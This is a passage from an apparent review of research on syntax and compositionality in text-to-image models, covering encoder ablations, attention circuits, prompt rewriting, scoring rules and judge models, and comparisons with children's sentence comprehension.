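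Encoders preserve word order by marking each vector with its position. The researchers could work out the exact position of most tokens from their vectors. If the tokenizer split a word, they averaged only over sentences in which the pieces formed that word. Otherwise "housework" and "workhouse", which consist of the same two tokens, would have been hard to tell apart.

They tested three models whose image generators are transformers, networks built around attention. A judge model, Gemma 3, compared pictures made from the averaged vectors with pictures made from the full ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons with each outcome:

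| Model | Prompts | Averaged vectors better | No clear difference | Full vectors better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | DrawBench | 27.6 | 35.1 | 37.2 |
| | GenEval | 26.5 | 42.1 | 31.4 |
| | COCO captions | 22.3 | 48.2 | 29.5 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | DrawBench | 21.0 | 34.9 | 44.1 |
| | GenEval | 18.4 | 55.3 | 26.4 |
| | COCO captions | 17.8 | 47.1 | 35.1 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | DrawBench | 14.8 | 39.2 | 46.0 |
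| | GenEval | 3.1 | 63.8 | 33.1 |
| | COCO captions | 8.9 | 57.6 | 33.5 |

In six of the nine settings, the averaged vectors did no worse in about 65% or more of comparisons. On DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, they did no worse in 54% to 63%. In a small study, 25 people saw no significant advantage for either kind of picture on about 60% of prompts. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that the image generator does most of the decoding of the sentence.

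The results were weaker on 1,065 long, detailed prompts. The averaged vectors did no worse in 47.2% of comparisons for Stable Diffusion 3, 57.0% for FLUX.1 and 41.5% for FLUX.2. Without the position information, these figures fell to 16.6%, 19.4% and 13.8%. The generators evidently use word order without needing the encoder's help, but on long prompts they also benefit from the context.

"No worse" is a lenient standard because the researchers told the judge to report no difference if both pictures were poor. GenEval's own scoring avoids this problem by checking each picture separately. Replacing the full vectors barely changed the overall score for Stable Diffusion 3 (66.0 to 63.9) or FLUX.1 (70.4 to 70.7), but FLUX.2 fell from 82.3 to 71.3. Its score for drawing two named objects fell from 92.7 to 58.9, and for giving two objects the right colors from 66.8 to 49.5. FLUX.2 is the newest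 of the three models and the only one that uses a large language model, Qwen3, as its encoder. It seems to depend more on its encoder than the others do, although leaving out an object isn't necessarily a failure of syntax.

The averages may also contain some grammatical information. "Dog" as the second word of a caption is usually the subject, so its average vector could resemble that of a typical subject. This would help with "the dog chases the man" but not with sentences with unusual structures.

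The larger gap is in the prompts. DrawBench and GenEval cover colors, counts and positions, but they were not designed to test attachment or quantifier scope. A model may be able to handle many of their prompts by pairing each color with the noun beside it, but that would not be enough for "the boy who has a telescope looks at the girl".

### Older generators

The same replacement ruined the pictures from two older models. On DrawBench, the averaged vectors matched or beat the original vectors in only 4% of comparisons for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Both models use a U-Net, an earlier type of image generator built largely from convolutions, which combine information from neighboring parts of the picture. Spingarn and colleagues infer that U-Nets depend on the encoder to interpret the sentence, while transformers can do this themselves.

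However, the U-Nets' pictures were unrelated to their prompts. If averaging the vectors had removed only the syntax, the pictures should still have contained the right objects. The averaged vectors may have been too unlike anything these models were trained on.

A smaller experiment is better evidence for the difference. Spingarn and colleagues trained a U-Net and a transformer of similar size on pictures of colored shapes, with the same text encoder for both. The averaged vectors did no worse in 67.6% of comparisons for the transformer and 26.3% for the U-Net.

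### Does a language-model encoder supply the syntax?

Yamaki and colleagues attribute more of the parsing to the encoder, because removing their paraphrases reduced Sana's performance much more than Stable Diffusion 1.4's, and Sana uses a language model as its encoder.

The color tests support the same conclusion. For "a blue banana and a green vase", CCG Diffusion adds text that puts the banana on the left and the vase on the right. Removing this text lowered the color score by 0.065 for Sana and 0.021 for Stable Diffusion. Removing the stronger attention guidance, which acts directly on the generator, lowered it by 0.012 for Sana and 0.032 for Stable Diffusion. The added text therefore helped Sana more than the guidance did, and the reverse was true for Stable Diffusion.

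But Sana also has a transformer, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a U-Net. If transformers can interpret word order themselves and U-Nets can't, the results would look the same whichever encoder each model used. Language models' skill with text doesn't settle the question either. *GRAN-TED* (2025) points out that an image generator typically receives a fixed set of vectors, so a language model's accuracy at answering questions is a poor guide to what those vectors convey. This might be one reason You and colleagues found that language models handle logical structure in text better than image models handle it in pictures.

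Combining the two studies' methods could decide the matter. A researcher would give Sana's generator the averaged vectors for these sentences:

- The boy who has a telescope looks at the girl.
- The boy looks at the girl who has a telescope.

If the right person still had the telescope in every picture, the generator would be working out the structure from the words and their order. If the boy, the girl and the telescope all appeared but the telescope was no longer reliably with the right person, the generator must have been relying on context from the encoder. If the pictures were incoherent, as they were for the U-Nets, the test would show nothing about syntax. Before the test, Sana would have to draw both scenes correctly from the full vectors.

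Another approach is to train four systems on the same pictures, pairing each text encoder (CLIP and Gemma 2) with each generator (a U-Net and a transformer). The experiment with colored shapes covers part of this design, because it varied the generator and kept the encoder the same.

### Circuits for "above" and "left of"

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) did the reverse, keeping the type of generator the same and varying the encoder. They trained small transformers from scratch on pictures of two shapes, with captions such as "red square is to the lower left of blue triangle". One encoder was T5, a language model that many image models use, and another was CLIP. A third gave each word a fixed list of random numbers, so it contained no knowledge of language.

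The table shows how often the largest version of each model put the shapes in the right arrangement:

| Encoder | Wording used in training | "The" added before the second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with positions | 84% | 86% |
| Random vectors without positions | 21% | 21% |
| T5 | 81% | 50% |
| CLIP | 76% | 78% |

When the generator received random vectors, it had to learn what "above" means and which shape it applies to. It succeeded when it also received the word positions, but it couldn't without them, because "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" then gave it the same input.

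Wang and colleagues traced how the generator with random vectors does this. It relies mainly on two attention heads, which are separate attention calculations within the network:

1. One head compares the relation word with every location in the picture. For "above", its scores are highest at the top and fall toward the bottom. The head uses them to mark where the first shape should go.
2. A later head connects the marked locations to the word for that shape, and the generator draws the shape there.

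The first head's score for location p and relation word r is:

score(p, r) = (W_q·e_p)ᵀ(W_k·t_r)

Here e_p is a vector for the location, t_r is a vector for the relation word, and W_q and W_k are matrices that the network learns. When the researchers blocked the first head's attention to the relation word, accuracy on relations fell from 67% to 33%. Blocking other heads had almost no effect.

In the generator trained with T5, by contrast, masking the relation word made little difference, but masking the word for the second shape made the arrangement much worse. T5 combines information from the whole sentence in each vector, and it had already put the relation into the vector for the second shape. The researchers confirmed this by editing that vector. When they subtracted the part that stood for "lower left" and added a multiple of the part for "lower right", the arrangement changed to match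 and the shapes kept their colors.

A transformer can therefore work out a simple relation itself or take it from the encoder, depending on the vectors it was trained with. Spingarn and colleagues cite this study to support their view that the generator works out the structure, whereas Wang and colleagues suggest that the encoder may be the bottleneck in real systems. The experiment shows what each arrangement can do but not which one large models use, so it is compatible with both views.

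The T5 version was also fragile. Adding "the" changed the second shape's vector in a way that resembled a change of relation, and the first shape shifted toward the lower left. The generator trained with CLIP also takes the relation from a noun's vector, but it worked well with "the", so this method doesn't necessarily make a generator fragile. The training captions also never had "the" before a shape, a problem that a model trained on ordinary captions wouldn't have.

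Wang and colleagues looked briefly at one such model, PixArt-Sigma, which also uses T5. It handled only 8 of 30 pairs of objects reasonably well. For "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the spatial information came from the relation word and some from the nouns, so this model appears to use both methods.

### Would it help to supply the parse?

If encoders recorded too little syntax, adding a parse tree should help. *Explicitly Representing Syntax Improves Sentence-to-Layout Prediction of Unexpected Situations* (Nuyts, Cartuyvels and Moens, 2024) tested this on a simpler task than generating an image. The systems took a caption and predicted a layout, a set of labeled boxes showing where each object should go. Some of the text encoders received only the words, while others also received brackets and labels marking the phrases.

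The test captions described either everyday scenes or unexpected ones, made by replacing an object in an ordinary caption with a random one. The scores below run from 0 to 1. They reward layouts that contain the right pairs of objects at the right distance from each other:

| Input to the layout predictor | Everyday scenes | Unexpected scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order (GPT-2) | 0.349 | 0.213 |
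| Words in normal order (GPT-2) | 0.375 | 0.229 |
| Words in normal order (LLaMA, 33 billion parameters) | 0.406 | 0.225 |
| Words and parse | 0.398 | 0.255 |
| Words and parse, with structural training | 0.379 | 0.318 |
| Words and a dummy parse, with structural training | 0.358 | 0.278 |

Shuffling the words made surprisingly little difference. The systems could usually predict a sensible layout from the objects alone, which is a reason to be cautious about high scores on everyday prompts. A much larger language model helped with everyday scenes but not with unexpected ones.

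The parse by itself helped only a little. The gain was much larger when Nuyts and colleagues added structural training, which rewards the system for keeping the predicted objects linked to positions in the sentence's parse tree. Part of that gain didn't require a correct parse. A dummy parse, which gave every sentence the same simple branching shape, raised the score to 0.278.

Probes suggest why the extra training was necessary. The researchers trained a classifier to decide whether a string of words was a constituent. It did well on the output of every text encoder they probed, including one that had received no brackets. But the information quickly faded in the later layers of the layout predictor unless the system had received structural training. Ordinary captions rarely require this information, so training on them did little to preserve it.

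The same could happen in an image generator trained on ordinary captions. A better encoder would then help little unless the training also included scenes that the nouns alone don't determine. Layout prediction is only an analogy, however, because these systems didn't generate images.

### When a language model rewrites the prompt

In systems that rewrite prompts, the rewriter may do some of the interpreting. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes one that reasons about ambiguous or complex prompts before rewriting them. It can turn "five apples" into a description of each apple's position, which helps the image generator draw the right number.

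*Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) measured how often eleven models draw both senses of a word, as DALL·E 2 did with "bat", and found that expanding the prompt with a language model made this less common. Rassin and colleagues had noticed that the more specific prompt "a fruit bat" produced only the animal. A language model could similarly rewrite "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope" as "a boy looks through a telescope at a girl". The language model would then have determined what "with a telescope" modifies, and the image generator would only have to draw an unambiguous scene.

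*Pixel is All You Need* (2026) shows how much a rewriter can contribute. It tested commercial image-editing models that let users turn rewriting off. The models had to work out an answer and write it in a box in the picture. With rewriting on, Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro averaged 91.7% across six tasks and Wan2.6-Image averaged 81.7%. With rewriting off, both left the box empty every time, even though the instruction, starting picture and random seed were the same. These tasks didn't test sentence structure, so the effect on attachment could be much smaller.

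Someone who only wants the right picture can credit a correct one to the system as a whole, whichever component parsed the sentence. To credit the image generator itself, an experimenter has to turn off prompt rewriting or at least record the rewritten prompt, and neither is always possible. GPT-Image-2.5 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image, for example, always run their language model.

The boundary between rewriter and encoder is also becoming less clear. Abdulrahman and colleagues trained a text encoder to reproduce the benefits of rewriting in its vectors, without producing a new prompt. Such a system has no rewriter to turn off or rewritten prompt to inspect, so a researcher would have to look for the added information in the vectors.

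## How are the pictures scored, and how do children do on the same sentences?

Almost every percentage reported for a text-to-image model depends on which pictures someone decided to count as correct. For an ordinary prompt, the scorer mostly decides how strict to be, but an ambiguous prompt also requires deciding which readings to accept. Comparing models with children is also difficult because children usually show what they understand by pointing, acting or answering, not by making a picture.

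### Four pictures, three scores

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model draws "The woman saw the man with the binoculars" four times:

1. The woman looks at the man through binoculars.
2. The woman looks at a man who is holding binoculars.
3. The woman looks through binoculars, but there is no man.
4. A man is holding binoculars, but there is no woman.

| Scoring rule | Correct pictures | Score |
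|---|---|---|
| Only the reading the user meant counts (the woman has the binoculars) | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Either reading counts | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Either reading counts, and the scorer sets aside pictures with a missing person | 2 of 2 | 100% |

The figure that matters to the user is 25%. The 100% is closer to a measure of how the model handles the sentence when it draws everything, but a model could also score 100% by leaving someone out whenever the sentence was hard. A study that excludes pictures from its scoring therefore needs to report how many it excluded.

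In 2022, Leivada and colleagues counted pictures with missing people as failures. DALL·E 2 scored 50% on "The man saw the boy in his car" because two of its four pictures failed to show a man, a boy and a recognizable act of seeing. The other two fit the sentence, so excluding the failures would have raised the score to 100%. Amouyal and colleagues, who tested DALL·E 3, put pictures without the man or the deer in a separate category instead of counting them as misreadings.

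The choice matters most for passives, where DALL·E 2 averaged 5%. If the scorers had set aside every picture that lacked the person named in the prompt, the prompts about the plate, the jar and the flowerpot would have had no pictures left to score, and "The glass was broken by the man" would have scored 100% based on one picture. But a missing person can also be a syntactic failure, since a model that can't interpret "by the woman" is unlikely to draw her. The prompt "a woman and a broken plate" would help identify the cause. If the woman appeared for that prompt but not for the passive, the problem would be the passive.

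### One success or most of them?

In June 2022 the blog Astral Codex Ten made a public bet on how soon image models would manage five difficult prompts. According to Surge AI, a data-labeling company, each prompt got ten pictures, and the blog would win if at least three of the prompts each had at least one perfectly correct picture.

This is a lenient rule. If a model draws a scene correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n pictures is:

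1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that is right 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. If all five prompts were equally hard, it would win the bet about 77% of the time. DALL·E 2 averaged roughly 30% in the 2022 study. At that success rate, with four pictures per prompt, a model would pass 76% of prompts if one correct picture was enough and 8% if more than half had to be correct.

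Even with an agreed rule, the outcome of the bet was disputed. A few months later the blog claimed victory based on pictures from Google's Imagen, counting the prompts about a cat, a llama and a basketball player as successes. Surge AI objected that none of the llamas had the required bell on its tail and none of the basketball players was recognizably a farmer.

The number of pictures also limits how precise a score can be. The standard error of a success rate p over n pictures is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that is right half the time, the standard error is 25 percentage points with four pictures, 11 with 20 and 5 with 100.

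### What the raters know

A rater who has read the prompt knows what to look for, and may accept an unclear picture as a match. Researchers can avoid this by showing raters a picture without its prompt and asking which of two sentences it came from. If the two sentences are a minimal pair, this directly measures the model's sensitivity to the difference between them, and guessing is right half the time. In an informal version of this test, Leivada and colleagues found that a person looking at DALL·E 2's pictures for "The man paints a picture of him" and "The man paints a picture of himself" couldn't tell which prompt any of them came from.

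Matching can still succeed for the wrong reason, for example if a rater notices that a model puts the first-named figure on the left.

In *LogicVal*, annotators describe each picture without seeing the prompt, which avoids both problems. This works well for cubes and spheres, but for the binoculars sentence, annotators would have to say who is holding what and who is looking at whom, and they may disagree about that.

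### Can a judge model score an ambiguous sentence?

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many studies use a judge model instead. This is risky when a sentence is ambiguous, because the judge has to interpret it too. If the judge is asked only whether a picture fits "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", and it takes the boy to have the telescope, it may reject a correct picture of the girl with it. The score then measures whether the image model and the judge favor the same reading.

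Asking about each reading separately, as the Text-to-image Ambiguity Benchmark does, removes that risk but still relies on the judge to see the difference. LaViSA, which Lee and colleagues released in June 2026, measures how well vision-language models do this. It has 700 ambiguous sentences, 100 in each of seven categories. Each sentence has two or three unambiguous versions, 1,503 in all, and DALL·E 3 drew a picture for each version. Two people who hadn't helped build the benchmark then matched the pictures to the unambiguous versions, and they chose the intended reading 92.9% of the time.

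The vision-language models received the ambiguous sentence, one picture and the possible readings, and had to choose the reading the picture showed. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which people and two of the models chose correctly. The "all" columns give the percentage of sentences for which a model chose correctly for every picture.

| Category | Example | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini: all | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2: all |
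|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb phrase | The man looked at a boy talking to a telephone | 96.5 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| Prepositional phrase | The woman approached the chair with a bag | 92.5 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 | 89.0 |
| Pronoun | The girl looks at the bird and the butterfly; it is red | 94.5 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 81.0 |
| Adjective | The girl holds the green chair and bag | 89.5 | 90.5 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 76.0 |
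| Verb modifier | A horse and a bird flying | 94.5 | 84.5 | 73.0 | 82.5 | 66.0 |
| Ellipsis | The lion eats the chicken. Also the cat. | 89.6 | 83.2 | 67.0 | 71.1 | 37.0 |
| Conjunction | The girl holds the laptop or the pen and the book | 93.3 | 85.0 | 60.0 | 73.0 | 31.0 |
| All categories | | 92.9 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 67.1 |

Both models matched people on verb-phrase and prepositional-phrase attachment. Some of their remaining errors on these attachments may come from DALL·E 3's pictures, since people also disagreed with the intended reading for 7.5% of the prepositional-phrase pictures.

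Ellipsis and conjunction were much harder for the models than for people, though the "all" scores for conjunction are low partly because each of those sentences has three pictures. Lee and colleagues examined the explanations that another model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, gave for its errors. In a picture of a lion and a cat both chasing a chicken, the model identified the cat as prey because the cat was a step ahead of the lion. In another, it misidentified what a girl was holding because a pen was tucked into her clothes. A judge that makes such errors could mark a correct picture wrong, or accept one that only has the right objects near each other.

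The "all" columns matter because a judge can score 50% on two-way choices by always giving the same answer. Gemma3-4B, a small open model, chose correctly for 52.5% of the verb-phrase pictures but got both pictures right for only 5 of the 100 sentences. Those five sentences account for 10 of its 105 correct choices, which leaves exactly one for each of the other 95 sentences. So for those 95, the model chose the same reading for both pictures.

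The effect of such a judge is easy to calculate. Let t be the true share of pictures in which the boy has the telescope. Let a be the share of those pictures that the judge labels correctly, and b the share it labels correctly when the girl has the telescope. The share of pictures in which the judge reports that the boy has it is:

m = a·t + (1 − b)·(1 − t)

If a and b are both 0.94, a true share of 80% is measured as 76%, which is close enough for most purposes. If a is 1 and b is 0.05, a true share of 20% is measured as 96%. Agreement between two judges, such as the substantial agreement in the tests of CCG Diffusion, doesn't rule out such an error, because both judges could have the same bias.

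LaViSA's scores are also close to a best case, because each of its pictures is meant to show one reading. Pictures drawn from an ambiguous prompt often show both readings or neither, and the models in this test couldn't give those answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on photorealistic pictures (92.2% correct) than on cartoons (83.4%). For attachment, a strong judge model that answers a separate question about each reading seems good enough, preferably with people checking a sample. For ellipsis and conjunction, people should do the scoring.

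### Comparing DALL·E with children

*A comparative investigation of compositional syntax and semantics in DALL·E* compares the models with children on the same sentences. Murphy, de Villiers and Morales prompted the models with sentences from comprehension tests that several hundred English-speaking children aged two to seven had already completed. They generated 20 pictures for each sentence, and nine adults judged them. The 2024 preprint covered only DALL·E 2, and the 2025 journal version added DALL·E 3. DALL·E 2's pictures did not match even the two-year-olds' accuracy in any condition.

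Scores based on twenty pictures and nine judges are much more dependable than scores based on four pictures. But the children took comprehension tests, while DALL·E had to produce a whole scene. A child who guesses between two pictures will be right half the time, whereas a model that draws at random will almost never produce a mother combing a boy's hair. The child also doesn't have to draw hands, combs or the right number of people.

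### Choosing, coloring and drawing

A child can score differently on the same sentences when the task changes. Pinto and Zuckerman (2018), in *Coloring Book*, tested 60 Dutch children aged three to eight on the same 24 sentences in two sessions. In one session, the children heard a sentence such as "The green monkey is scratched by the red monkey" and chose among three colored pictures. In the other, they heard the sentence and used a tablet to color in a line drawing of one monkey scratching another. Their choices and coloring showed which monkey they thought was scratching the other.

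The 58 children in the analysis averaged 80% when choosing and 85% when coloring, a small but statistically significant difference. Half of them did better when coloring and 31% did better when choosing. Pinto and Zuckerman argue that choosing is harder because it makes children compare interpretations that would never have occurred to them. A second experiment tested the vocabulary of immigrant children who were new to Dutch, and they scored lower when coloring than when choosing. Picture choice can therefore underestimate or overestimate children's ability.

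The coloring results support part of the 2022 claim about children. Preschoolers were almost perfect on passives with action verbs such as "scratch", whereas children in an earlier picture-choice study were 81% correct on passives without a "by" phrase and 71% correct on those with one. The preschoolers were also more than 90% correct on "him" and "himself", which Dutch children often confuse in other tests until they are five or six. There were too few answers to analyze each construction properly, but the results suggest that some of the apparent gaps in children's grammar come from the tests.

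Coloring is still very different from drawing, because the page already shows two monkeys and a scratch. The child only has to assign the roles, which makes coloring a good test of syntax. An image-editing model could do the same task with the line drawing as its input and the sentence as its instruction, and missing monkeys would then rarely be a problem.

Researchers can also give an image generator a choice task. They add noise to a finished picture of a dog chasing a man and have the network predict that noise twice, once with the prompt "the dog chases the man" and once with "the man chases the dog". If the network uses word order correctly, its prediction should on average be more accurate with the first prompt. Like the children's tests, this doesn't depend on drawing skill, but it requires access to the network, which rules out closed models such as DALL·E.

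None of these studies had children draw the sentences from scratch. The AI researcher Felix Hill bet that children's ability to sketch a described arrangement of cubes would improve clearly between ages four and twelve, and would depend on whether they heard the description once or could reread it. Hill still judged DALL·E less systematic than young children.

### How five-year-olds handle attachment

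Leivada and colleagues write that children aged three to five "can readily generate both parses" of sentences like the one with the magnifying glass. The study they cite, *Children's comprehension of two types of syntactic ambiguity*, only tested whether the children accepted readings that the context supported, and the children rejected more of these than adults did.

Children do much worse when they have to abandon a first interpretation. Trueswell, Sekerina and colleagues (1999), in *The kindergarten-path effect*, gave sixteen five-year-olds instructions such as "Put the frog on the napkin in the box". The children sat in front of a frog on a napkin, an empty napkin, an empty box and another animal. The sentence has one sensible structure, in which "on the napkin" identifies the frog and the box is the destination. But a listener who has heard only "Put the frog on the napkin" will probably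 take the napkin to be the destination.

The children carried out about 60% of these instructions incorrectly. Almost every error involved the empty napkin. Some children put a frog there and stopped, and others moved it to the napkin and then on to the box. All sixteen children made at least one error. Adding a second frog, which gives a listener a reason to ask which frog the speaker means, didn't improve their performance. *The role of executive function in the processing and acquisition of syntax* reports that several later studies replicated the effect.

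Children made errors only 3% of the time on the unambiguous control sentence, "Put the frog that's on the napkin in the box". They understood the structure and could perform the action, so the difficulty lay in the temporary ambiguity. DALL·E 2 failed even on sentences that are never ambiguous, such as "The man is watering the plant" with the nouns reversed. The model and the children do differ, but "routinely master" overstates how well children handle ambiguity.

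Children also rely on different clues than adults do. In *Word vs. World Knowledge*, Yacovone, Shafto and colleagues (2021) played sentences such as "You can tickle the frog with the feather" to 72 children, mostly aged five, and 72 adults. Each participant had a large feather, a toy frog holding a small feather, another tool and another animal. Their actions showed whether they had attached "with the feather" to the verb, by using a feather to tickle the frog, or to the noun, by tickling the frog by hand.

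The researchers varied the verb and whether the object was a plausible tool for the action. Some verbs, such as "tickle", often occur with an instrument, while others, such as "hug", more often occur with a description of the thing hugged. An example of an implausible tool is the rake in "talk to the bunny with the rake". Both factors affected how people of all ages interpreted the sentences, but adults gave more weight to plausibility and children relied mainly on the verb. The children did know which tools made sense, since they picked the plausible one 83% of the time in a separate experiment, compared with 93% for adults. According to Yacovone and colleagues, earlier studies show that children fail to revise a first interpretation until about age eight.

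Five-year-olds depend heavily on lexical statistics, such as how often a verb occurs with an instrument, which complicates the criticism that image models follow these statistics instead of grammar. But the children use them to choose between two structures that the sentence allows. A model that draws a man watering a plant when the prompt describes a plant watering a man produces a scene that the sentence doesn't allow.

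### What children make of "each"

The 2022 paper also states that children aged three to five can accurately use indefinite pronouns, and it counts "each" as one. The study it cites for this, by van Hout, Harrigan and de Villiers, is about the choice between "the" and "a", not indefinite pronouns. Schaeffer, van Witteloostuijn and de Haan (2015), in *Overgeneration of Indefinite Articles in Autism and SLI*, list it among studies of that choice, and *Definite-indefinite article choice development in Dutch child language* (2017) reuses its method to test articles.

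Research on "each" itself points to a later age. *Child-Like Adults* (de Koster, Hendriks and Spenader, 2021) reviews studies in which children judged whether a sentence such as "Each boy is building a snowman" fits a scene. Adults almost always take the sentence to mean one snowman per boy. Children don't consistently reject it for a scene of boys building a single snowman together until about age seven. Younger children often seem not to realize that "each" rules out a shared snowman.

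The DALL·E 2 prompt about three boys each wearing a hat wouldn't reveal this weakness in a child, because boys can't share a hat. The prompt about two cars each painted a different color is more demanding, but the snowman studies don't show how children would interpret it.

Children make a different error with "every". *The Lexicon and Morphosyntax of Child Spanish as Predictors of Inhibition* describes an experiment in which children aged three to five saw several boys, each riding an elephant, and one elephant without a rider. Asked "Is every boy riding an elephant?", they said no and pointed to the spare elephant. A child who makes this mistake would probably still draw the sentence correctly, with one boy on each elephant, and a judge who saw only the drawing would give it full marks.

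## Do the failures show that the models lack compositionality?

Leivada and colleagues began with wrong pictures and ended with a conclusion about current AI in general. They did not set out their argument in steps, but it amounts to this:

1. DALL·E 2 drew the wrong scene for most of the short sentences in the study.
2. A system that worked out meaning from syntax would have drawn the right scene for most of them.
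3. So DALL·E 2 did not work out meaning from syntax.
4. It had a huge amount of training data, so the failures did not come from mere details of implementation.
5. So they came from the computational principles of current AI systems, which differ in kind from those behind human language.

The first step is sound, although they also describe the results as "at or near chance", which makes little sense for most of the prompts, because a random picture would almost never show a woman breaking a vase. Only the reversed sentences have a useful baseline, since a model that ignores word order can score at most 50% on them.

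The argument supports up to three conclusions, and each needs different evidence:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 draws such sentences badly | Enough pictures for a fair sample of sentences, with a scoring rule chosen in advance |
| DALL·E 2 does not represent the structure of such sentences | Failures that remain after ruling out other causes, or a look inside the system |
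| Systems of this kind cannot represent it | A definition of the kind, and a reason why no choice of training would help |

The 2022 study supports the claim that DALL·E 2 drew badly. The other two conclusions depend on steps 2 and 4, and on what it means to lack compositionality.

### Weaker and stronger senses

Taken literally, the principle of compositionality is about the meanings of sentences, so a model can't have it or lack it. "The plant waters the man" has the same meaning whatever DALL·E 2 draws. When people say that a model lacks compositionality, they may mean any of these:

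- It can't combine familiar things in a new picture.
- It isn't systematic. For example, it can draw a dog chasing a man but not a man chasing a dog.
- It doesn't reach the right scene by combining the meanings of phrases, even when the scene is right.

DALL·E 2 could clearly combine familiar things. Conwell and Ullman mention its strikingly good pictures of a baby daikon radish in a tutu walking a poodle. But by their demanding standard, a model that draws relations correctly only some of the time is, to that extent, not compositional. They reason that failures such as the cup on a spoon cast doubt on successes such as the spoon in a cup.

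That is a good reason to doubt a particular success, but perfect reliability is too strict a test of whether a system has a mechanism. People would also fail it, since they misread most of the garden-path sentences about washing the dog. Russin and colleagues cite a related point from the philosopher Robert Hadley, that a programmer could write a system with explicit symbols and rules that still failed to be systematic. Unsystematic behavior therefore doesn't prove that a system has no rules for combining meanings.

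### Competence and performance

Step 2 assumes that a system with the right knowledge would show it in its pictures. Linguists distinguish competence (what someone knows about a language) from performance (what they do with it on a particular occasion). A speaker who loses track of a long sentence in a noisy room has a performance problem. Leivada and colleagues urge AI researchers to respect this distinction, but they infer a lack of competence almost entirely from performance.

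A language model can fail a test of compositionality with one prompt and pass it with another. Russin and colleagues describe a task called SCAN, in which a system converts instructions such as "walk left" into actions. To test composition, researchers show the system simple instructions such as "walk twice" and then test it on harder combinations it has not seen. On one such test, a version of GPT-3 scored 16.7% with a standard prompt and 99.7% with better prompts, such as ones with worked examples ordered from easy to hard. A researcher who had tried only the standard prompt could easily have concluded that the model was unable to do the task.

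Prompting can also fail to reveal what an image generator is able to do. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) followed small diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise) as they learned to combine properties such as size and color. In an experiment with three properties, plain prompting did not fully bring out the models' ability to combine them. The pictures were very simple, so the result does not show that prompting hid such an ability in DALL·E 2.

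The distinction lets anyone defend a failing model by saying that it has a competence it never shows. Critics could also reply that an ability which depends so heavily on the prompt is too fragile to count. The defense therefore needs independent evidence, such as success on a different task or a measurement inside the system.

Separate tests of the parts can supply some of that evidence. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) split captions into their elements and tested vision-language models on each element, first alone and then within the full caption, with the same error introduced in both cases. The drop in performance between the two tests, which the paper calls the integration gap, measures the models' difficulty in combining the elements.

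The same design would work for drawing. Before blaming syntax for a bad picture of "the boy looks at the girl who has a telescope", a researcher would check that the model can separately draw a girl with a telescope and a boy looking at a girl. If it fails on those, its picture of the full sentence provides little evidence about how it handles syntax.

### Four explanations of a wrong picture

Suppose the model can draw all the parts. A user asks for "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", wants the girl to have the telescope, and gets a picture in which the boy has it. There are at least four explanations:

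- The model never worked out any structure.
- The text encoder worked it out, but the image generator didn't use it.
- The model used the structure, but a strong habit from its training data overrode it.
- The model drew a legitimate reading that the user didn't want.

Three tests can tell these apart. Two use clear sentences, such as "the boy who has a telescope looks at the girl" and "the boy looks at the girl who has a telescope". In one test, both scenes should be about equally familiar, and in the other, the requested scene should be unfamiliar. The third test looks for the structure inside the system. If only one explanation applies, the results should be:

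| Explanation | Clear sentences, both scenes familiar | Clear sentence, unfamiliar scene | Structure found inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parse | About half right | Mostly wrong | No |
| Parse lost on the way to the picture | About half right | Mostly wrong | Yes, in the text encoder |
| Strong habit | Mostly right | Wrong, with the usual scene instead | Yes |
| Legitimate but unwanted reading | Mostly right | Mostly right | Yes |

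The internal test has to be stricter than an ordinary probe, because a probe can succeed by picking up word order. A researcher could train the probe on active sentences and test it on passives. If it still identified who was doing what, the vectors would probably contain more than the order of the nouns.

The 2022 prompts rarely separate these explanations. The plant watering the man, which the models never drew, is an unfamiliar scene, and three of the four explanations predict failure on those. The image of the girl with the magnifying glass may show a legitimate reading of its prompt. Some later results are more informative. In Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, scores were equally poor whether the cat chased the mouse or the mouse chased the cat, which a strong habit of drawing one direction would not predict.

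The choice of sentence matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model without a parse always draws the man watering the plant, while a model with a parse but a strong bias toward that scene draws it 90% of the time. The first model would certainly get twelve out of twelve pictures wrong, and the second would do so with probability 0.9¹² = 0.28. Twelve wrong pictures would therefore favor "no parse" by a factor of only 3.5.

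Now suppose a model draws "the goat chases the sheep" and its reverse four times each and gets all eight pictures right. If it ignores word order and draws the goat as the chaser with probability p, the chance of this is at most:

p⁴ · (1 − p)⁴ ≤ (1/4)⁴ = 1/256

A model that uses word order and is right 90% of the time would get all eight right with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43, about 110 times the probability for a model that guesses between two options. So a few successes on a well-chosen pair can be stronger evidence than many failures on an unfamiliar scene, although they would show only that the model uses word order.

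### A large amount of data, but of what?

Step 4 uses the size of DALL·E 2's training set as evidence that more training would not have helped, without considering what the data contained. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained models on pictures that combined four shapes with eight colors, leaving out some of the 32 combinations, then prompted them for the missing ones. The number of different combinations in training mattered more than the number of pictures. A model could therefore be trained on billions of pictures that still have too little variety in who does what to whom.

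Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) also point to the training data in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey of failures on negation, counting and spatial relations. Their first explanation is that captions almost never contain explicit negation. They cite rates of about 0.4% for the COCO captions, 0.6% for LAION-400M and 2.5% for CC12M. Scenes with more than five of the same object make up less than 2% of training samples.

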